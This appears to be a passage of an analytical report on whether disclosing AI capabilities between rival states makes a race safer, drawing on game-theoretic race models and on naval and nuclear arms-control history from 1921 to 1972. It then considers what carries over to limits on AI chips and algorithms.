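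| 20 | 88 percent | 89 percent | 24 percent |

Disclosure can therefore reduce competition or intensify it. Rivals usually compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be careful. If they discover that the gap is narrow, they cut safety to get in front.

The first row is an exception. When luck matters a lot, two level states take no risks, but a state that is behind still gives up some safety to improve its odds. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper that uses a different model, also finds that a race with a capable follower can be more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high. It compares the follower to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race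 Experiment* (2026) also suggests that being behind makes development less safe, though its race was short and stylized and its analysis of race position was exploratory.

### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Nobody knows in advance whether disclosure will reveal a wide gap or a narrow one, so it should be judged by the average risk across all the pairs of states that might be racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates this average for a simpler race in which the best performer always wins. It compares three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. The paper's formulas give the following risks for two teams.

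| Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble. In the first row, where the teams are bitter enemies, openness is more dangerous than secrecy. The order reverses in the second row, where enmity is lower and capability varies less.

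Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized this model by adding luck. The earlier model is the limit of theirs as decisiveness becomes infinite and luck stops affecting who wins. They prove that the race is always at least as safe when no state knows any capabilities, even its own, as when each state knows only its own. In both cases, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When all capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at very high decisiveness than at very low decisiveness.

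Whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness, *m*. In the main example, with *μ* = 1.44 and *η* = 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below 6, and private information is safer above that. States that know they are close in capability respond strongly to decisiveness, because a small cut in safety may win the race when *m* is high but achieves little when *m* is low. States that know only their own capability respond less because they expect a wider gap.

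A decisiveness of 6 is fairly high. Two randomly chosen states in this example differ in capability by 0.48 on average, and at *m* = 6 the more capable one would win about 95 percent of the time if both were equally careful. Openness also need not add much risk. In the limit where the best performer always wins, the risk with the example's values is about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public.

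It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think a race more decisive when they are sure how to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily to get the bomb sooner. AI developers know fairly well that more computing power produces better models, which suggests that an AI race would be highly decisive. But that still depends heavily on whether a lead in models helps a state extend its lead.

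The model may also understate the danger, because in its basic version only the winner can cause a disaster. In an AI race, the loser may run dangerous systems too. When each state contributes half of the overall safety, a state gets less benefit from its own caution. With enmity at 0.9 and all capabilities unknown, each state chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than in the basic version, unless it would have chosen complete safety there.

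### What two optimists would learn

None of these models includes bargaining. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat such a race as a negotiation over shares, because the winner may gain so much. Applying their results to mutual optimism is therefore an inference that goes beyond their findings.

If each state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, and each state knows only its own, a state in the upper half will think it is probably ahead. When two rivals both think this, they are both in the upper half, so the average gap between them is half the average for all pairs. Mutual optimism of this kind is therefore a sign that the race is close. It is a weaker sign if the optimism comes from flattering reports, because a government can receive those however far behind it is.

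In the earlier example, states A and B have capabilities of 80 and 85 out of 100. These become 1.6 and 1.7 on the scale of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* at 2, and enmity is set at 1. If each state knows only its own capability, B wins with a safety level of 0.85, and the risk of disaster is 15 percent. If both learn each other's capabilities, B cuts its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 90 percent.

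The same disclosure could remove the obstacle to a deal by getting the two sides to agree on each side's odds of winning, unless they still disagree about who will catch up or what will decide the contest. The new danger also makes racing worse for both sides, so both have more reason to sign. But if the talks fail, they will be in a much worse race than before.

Whether disclosure is worth the gamble depends on how likely the talks are to succeed. Suppose the two states can't agree without disclosure, and a deal would remove all the danger. For A and B, disclosure lowers the risk only if it produces a deal more than 83 percent of the time. For an average pair of states on this scale, disclosure without a deal raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent, so a success rate above 20 percent is enough. The states would be safer if they settled the terms first, perhaps by making them depend on a later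 test, and revealed their capabilities only once both were bound, though this works only if the side shown to be behind keeps its word.

### Why states hide or exaggerate their strength

A state can correct its rival's beliefs only if the rival believes what it says, and the rival has good reason to be suspicious. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he wanted to persuade the United States that it had fallen too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

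Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. That seems doubtful, because disclosure would mostly have revealed the Soviet Union's weakness. The United States also built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, although it knew for most of that time that it was ahead.

States also conceal strength. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, consider two states that start with no secrets and invest in arms before they bargain. They show that each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war. On this account, the states themselves produce the uncertainty about who is stronger.

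A strong state could in principle prove its strength. David Lindsey, who ran the test on naval battles, describes an example in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (2015). In 1862 a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already heard several such demands and refused to give up without proof. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

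If states could always prove their strength this easily, strong states would do so, and a rival could take silence as a sign of weakness. But Lindsey argues that both strong and weak states may prefer to keep their secrets, because an opponent who knows their plans can prepare for them. The same applies to AI if proving a lead would help the rival copy the work behind it.

Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning if it keeps its strength secret and a 45 percent chance if it reveals it, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. Racing in secret is worth 0.55 to the state. Its rival would concede no more than 0.50 after disclosure, so the state keeps its strength secret. In general, a state will reveal its strength only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined losses from racing.

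Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a secret military capability when it can be duplicated and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. By this reasoning, a government should be fairly willing to show off a huge data centre, which a rival can't quickly match, but much less willing to reveal a new training method. Each side would then know a good deal about the other's computing power but little about its algorithms, and could still be too optimistic about how its own algorithms compare.

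### Channels for credible disclosure

Public benchmarks are the easiest source of information to get, and they are better for exposing bluffs than for finding hidden strength. A high score on a well-guarded test is hard to fake, so it shows at least that much capability, but a low score proves little because the developer may have a better unreleased model.

Unreleased models can create mutual optimism even when both countries accept the public scores. Suppose America's released models are seven months ahead of China's, and each country's internal models are eight months ahead of its released ones. Chinese officials who compared their internal models with America's released ones would think China was a month ahead. American officials making the same mistake would think their own lead was 15 months. Careful officials would allow for the rival's hidden models, but would have to guess how good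 those were.

Hidden progress also makes restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that could hold development to the pace of safety research. Each firm sees what the other has built only after a delay, so a firm that starts racing can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. A longer delay makes racing more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

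How much delay the firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous racing is. In an illustrative case, a year of full-speed development raises the logarithm of a firm's own profits by 0.5 and lowers its rival's by 0.3. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. If moving ahead of safety research carries a constant disaster risk of 15 percent a year, mutual restraint can hold with a delay of up to 22 months. At 12 percent, it can hold with a delay of only up to eight months, and below 10 percent it fails however short the delay. At 25 percent or more, the firms can tolerate any delay because racing isn't worth the danger.

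The model assumes that a new system brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. This is questionable for AI, because a developer can use an unreleased system for research, and the system could do harm inside the company. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, studies firms that can't properly observe whether a rival has stopped. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, which leads to a war of attrition.

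Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators, such as the AI-testing organization METR, inside companies. Evaluators could report how capable the internal models are without publishing how they work. But Beijing and Washington would probably each give little weight to reports from an organization based in the other's country. Wilder was convinced because he counted the guns himself. A joint team, or a test that each side helps to write and watches the other take, would come closer to letting both sides check for themselves.

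Evaluators couldn't keep governments calm for long by announcing the gap only when it is wide. Governments that knew this rule would take silence to mean that the race was close.

Testing exchanges of the kind Bessent expects would not necessarily reveal how strong either side's best models are, and they carry some risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work could expose sensitive information about strategic technology.

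A warning about a specific danger can unintentionally reveal its sender's capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped others fix the flaws, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem for two laboratories. In the model, a more advanced laboratory loses more if its rival speeds up, so it withholds warnings more often. In one numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of public warnings. This share falls to 8 percent if laboratories can also report confidentially to the people who fix the flaws.

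That remedy works because the rival doesn't see the confidential reports. It wouldn't help with the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September, because the rival receives the warnings. A government that expected its warnings to speed up the other side's program might report only incidents that revealed nothing about its best models.

Intelligence gathering avoids the problem of trust, because the observed state doesn't choose what the other side sees. But it can also transfer the technology itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A government that secretly learns its rival's strength also corrects only its own beliefs, so its rival remains as optimistic as before.

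## What happened when naval and nuclear rivals thought they had the edge?

Governments faced the same problem when they negotiated over battleships and later over nuclear weapons. Historians can now read many of the memos in which officials judged their own side's strength, so these negotiations offer some test of whether rivals can agree when each believes it is ahead.

### Battleships, 1921 to 1936

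At the Washington Conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed that the naval powers stop building battleships for ten years. It also proposed fixing the ratio of the American, British and Japanese fleets at 5:5:3, according to *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from the Japanese archive JACAR.

All three navies had reason to be confident. Britain had just beaten Germany, and its senior admiral, David Beatty, vowed never to surrender "supremacy of the sea to America", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. American shipyards could outbuild any other country's if Congress paid. Japan's admirals thought they could defeat an American fleet that had to cross the Pacific if their own fleet was large enough.

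Naval planners reckoned that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength, so Japan asked for 70 percent of American strength instead of 60. At 70 percent, an attacking American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and Japan could expect to win. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 times as strong, and Japan could expect to lose. By this rule, no ratio could satisfy both navies, because one of them would always expect to lose.

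American codebreakers helped settle the matter. On 28 November, Tokyo told its delegation that it could accept 60 percent if pressed, and Herbert Yardley's small office in New York had read the message by 2 December. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, an official American history, says Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes then only had to keep pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later. By the history's own estimate, its story may be only 80 percent true, but it includes the telegram's number and dates. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a state that offers little risks a breakdown because it doesn't know the least its rival would accept. Hughes knew Japan's minimum, so he could insist on 60 percent without that risk.

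Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato, accepted the ratio over his officers' protests, citing Japan's finances and its relations with the United States, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). In return, he asked Britain and the United States to limit the defences of their forward bases in the western Pacific. Hughes agreed because he believed Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines. The National Interest concludes that this gave Japan naval dominance in the region. One American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), called the outcome "an unprecedented naval victory" for Japan and the quarrel over ratios a cloud of dust.

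*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes the Washington Naval Treaty as giving the United States an advantage in battleship tonnage and Japan an advantage in the western Pacific. Because the two governments cared about different things, each could believe it had done well, while officers on both sides could believe their own government had lost.

The treaty needed no inspectors because battleships were hard to hide. They were enormous, took years to finish and usually stood in open yards. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty as confident that it would soon hear "from one source or another" if anyone started building one. Spies couldn't detect a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought such an excess hardly mattered. The lack of inspectors suited Britain, which feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

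The limits held for more than a decade, although Maurer notes that Japan and Germany cheated on their naval commitments. Japan then gave notice that it would leave, and the last conference failed in 1936. A U.S. Naval Institute article reports that American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they would win any race that followed. The Los Angeles Times announced, "So now for a naval race!" Japan was by then designing battleships nearly twice the treaty's size limit, hoping that quality would make up for numbers. Both sides apparently expected to do well without a treaty, and neither tried very hard to save it. The Americans were right that they could outbuild Japan, but the two countries still went to war.

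### The atomic monopoly, 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect every country. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls afterwards.

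Each plan favored the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet program while the American bombs still existed, whereas Gromyko's would have removed the bombs while Soviet scientists kept working. The disagreement resembles the one between a leader that wants a freeze and a follower that expects to catch up.

American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, while the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted three or four. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb four years later. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought 1953 the most likely date. A government has much more to lose by giving up a monopoly it expects to last 20 years than one it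 expects to last four.

Even so, a better American estimate might not have saved the plan. Stalin had strong reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of the Soviet Union whatever the Americans believed, and the Soviets would not give up their veto. The obstacle was not ignorance of the danger either. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that many people at the time, including members of the elite, saw nuclear technology as an existential risk.

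### The test ban, 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections, but the Soviet Union regarded compulsory inspections as espionage, according to Coe and Vaynman's appendix.

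American officials said the test ban would preserve their country's advantage. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate the ban might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. McNamara also told the West German chancellor that Western strength had made the treaty possible and that both countries should keep expanding their forces.

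It is less clear what President Kennedy believed. By Cameron's account, he had realized that even a first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. The talk of superiority may therefore have been meant mainly to win over senators and allies.

The Soviet Union could also claim a lead, since in 1961 it had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. But Cameron says it signed the ban on atmospheric tests for other reasons. Khrushchev had given up on confrontation after the Cuban missile crisis and wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, which the ban would make harder.

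The treaty is still in force, but it did little to slow the arms race. Both countries carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

### Missile defences and multiple warheads, 1969 to 1972

When Richard Nixon took office in 1969, the Soviet Union was building missiles so fast that he wrote it had "closed the gap". But Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than any the Soviets could build. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", according to a memo that Maurer quotes.

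In Maurer's account, the Pentagon's terms closely followed what it could expect to build without an agreement. In March 1969 Laird proposed a missile defence with a dozen sites. The Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a tie, and Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest. They then favoured a strict limit, which would stop the Soviets from building more than Congress would allow the United States to build. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

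That summer the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. The Pentagon began demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. Later it wanted thousands of interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviets kept a single site near Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites.

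The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty won support from American officials who disagreed about missile defence. Officials who thought missile defences were dangerous got a permanent limit on them. Others, who thought the United States would win a race to build them, could continue research and some testing, and expected to use the treaty's withdrawal clause when the technology and Congress were ready. The United States withdrew in 2002.

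A second agreement, signed the same day as part of the SALT I talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States kept about 1,050 silos for land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600, and the Soviets could also have more launchers on submarines. Washington accepted the smaller numbers partly because it led in MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Cameron reports that the administration expected to have around 3,200 of these warheads when the freeze ended in 1977.

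The freeze did not cover MIRVs, and neither side had made a serious offer to ban them. In 1970 the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, proposed a ban on testing and deployment that would have stopped the Soviets from catching up. The proposal also included inspections that Washington had good reason to think Moscow would refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have let its engineers test MIRVs and learn what the Americans already knew.

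American MIRVs entered service in June 1970. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. Some of the Soviet missiles were large enough to carry ten warheads, compared with three on the American Minuteman III. American planners spent the rest of the decade worrying that Soviet warheads could destroy their silos in a first strike. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs before the United States deployed them.

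A ban on MIRVs may not have been possible. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials worried in 1964 that warhead inspections would reveal American secrets. But radars and listening posts could observe flight tests from outside a country, and a state was unlikely to rely on a MIRV it had never tested. A ban on flight tests might therefore have worked if Washington had wanted one before finishing its own.

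### What explains the record

Cameron thinks American presidents needed a technological lead to reassure allies and sceptics at home, so they signed limits that did not reduce that lead. Maurer thinks governments often use the treaty itself to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman put more weight on the transparency–security trade-off, which makes states refuse the inspections that many limits would need.

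Coe and Vaynman also argue that a belief in superiority can't by itself prevent a deal, because even a government that wants to be superior should prefer to get there as cheaply as possible. This is persuasive if the other side accepts that it is behind. A leader with a 70 percent chance of winning and a follower that puts its own chance at 30 percent can agree on unequal limits and save money. But if both believe they lead, a single limit can't make both superior. Mutual optimism can therefore still prevent a deal, unless the two sides want to be superior in different things, as Japan and the United States did in 1922.

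The table compares the proposals by whether each side could claim an advantage under the terms and whether each could check the other from outside.

| Proposal | Who could claim an advantage | Could each side check from outside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship ratios, 1922 | Both, by different measures | Yes | Signed |
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | Each only under its own plan | No | Failed |
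| Ban on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Both, by different measures | Yes | Signed |
| Freeze on missiles and bombers, 1964 | United States | Not well enough for Washington | Failed |
| Ban on MIRVs, 1970 | Each only under its own plan | Tests yes, deployed warheads no | Failed |
| Missile defences and launchers, 1972 | Both, by different measures | Yes | Signed |

The two explanations fit these cases about equally well, because where both sides could claim an advantage, both could also check compliance from outside. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement reached in 1972 after the freeze proposed in 1964 had failed. But the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, and by 1972 it had caught up. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, so part of the change was in how much Washington trusted them.

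Two interwar episodes distinguish the explanations more clearly. The same governments that limited battleships failed to limit aircraft and armies. British officials complained of the "narrow line" between commercial and military aviation, and American officials could not see how to verify the boundary. This supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation. But the naval limits also collapsed, even though battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922. Japan's ambitions and the confidence on both sides can explain that collapse, but problems with verification can't.

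Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that a meaningful agreement is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to replace it. He repeats the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. His main historical evidence is that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American ones came after the ABM Treaty. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, similarly finds that arms control has disadvantaged the United States for a century.

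Much of the build-up consisted of the multiple warheads that Washington had chosen not to limit. This shows that a partial limit moves the competition to weapons it doesn't cover, which is a different problem from conflicting aims. Hostile states have also signed agreements that required them to give something up. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which eliminated a whole class of missiles and came out of a tense period. They add that although the Soviets were then violating the ABM Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, neither that treaty nor the INF talks collapsed. Trachtenberg can answer that Moscow later violated the INF treaty as well, which led the United States to leave it.

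A handful of famous cases can't prove any of these theories. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and those discussed here are roughly 2 percent of them. All the agreements discussed here involve the United States, and historians know far more about what American officials believed than about what Soviet officials believed. The record also leaves out proposals that governments never made because they thought them hopeless.

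### When doubt helps

Vaynman theorizes that enemies agree more readily when political upheaval makes them less sure of each other. At a meeting with Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides reach the INF treaty, which they signed three months later.

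Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 0.2 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 0.4 without inspections but only 0.1 with them. The inspections themselves do 0.04 of harm, mostly by exposing the state's secrets.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.14 | 0.13 |
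| 50 percent | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 90 percent | −0.34 | −0.11 |

A state that is almost sure its rival would cheat will not sign an agreement. If a change of leadership in the rival state lowers the estimated chance of cheating to 50 percent, an agreement with intrusive inspections becomes just worth the risk. Vaynman calls this "risking". She also describes "hedging", in which states that used to trust each other begin to have doubts and sign a formal agreement, with light monitoring, to cover what they had left informal.

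Doubt about a rival's intentions can thus help states reach an agreement, even though doubt about its strength can prevent one. Vaynman's argument implies that if Washington and Beijing are each nearly certain the other would cheat on an AI limit, the best opportunity for an agreement may come after a political change in one of them.

But governments also have to think an agreement is worth pursuing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Washington and Moscow had extended it for five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes, and its terms allowed no second extension. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) had already found little interest among the great powers in new talks. He argues that the Cuban missile crisis made leaders feel the danger of having no agreement,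 and that nothing since has had the same effect. Each government also fears that if it seems eager, its rival will demand political concessions. He thinks a new crisis might not help, since it could convince one side that brinkmanship works.

### What carries over to AI

Computer chips are the closest thing in AI to battleships, because inspectors can count them. But the data centres that hold them can switch quickly from civilian to military work, like the aircraft factories that negotiators failed to control between the wars.

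An arms limit that covers only what is easy to count can leave room for a buildup, as happened with MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads. The United States put 1,650 warheads on 550 Minuteman III missiles, but the freeze applied to launchers, so these counted as 550. Better algorithms would similarly let a state build more capable AI under a cap on chips, and they would be harder to notice than the added warheads, which required new missiles and flight tests.

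AI develops much faster than these weapons did. A battleship took years to build, and the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about five years after the United States. Chinese AI developers appear to be months behind American ones. If the leader refuses to limit its best technology, as the United States did in 1970, its rival may have that technology within a year. The comparison fails if AI systems begin to improve themselves so quickly that a follower never catches up, because no lead in ships or warheads ever grew that way.

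AI also differs in that private companies own the leading models, whereas governments owned the battleships and the bombs. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites that play no part in national security, because inspectors would see fewer state secrets there. That helps little with AI, because a rival would most like to see the company's own methods.

Private funding also changes what a government can expect without a deal. Hughes conceded the Pacific bases, and Laird accepted a limit on missile defences, because each thought Congress would refuse to pay for more. Investors fund most AI development, so an American president has less reason to expect the country's program to stall. If investors lost confidence and cut funding, a president might want limits for the same reason Laird did.
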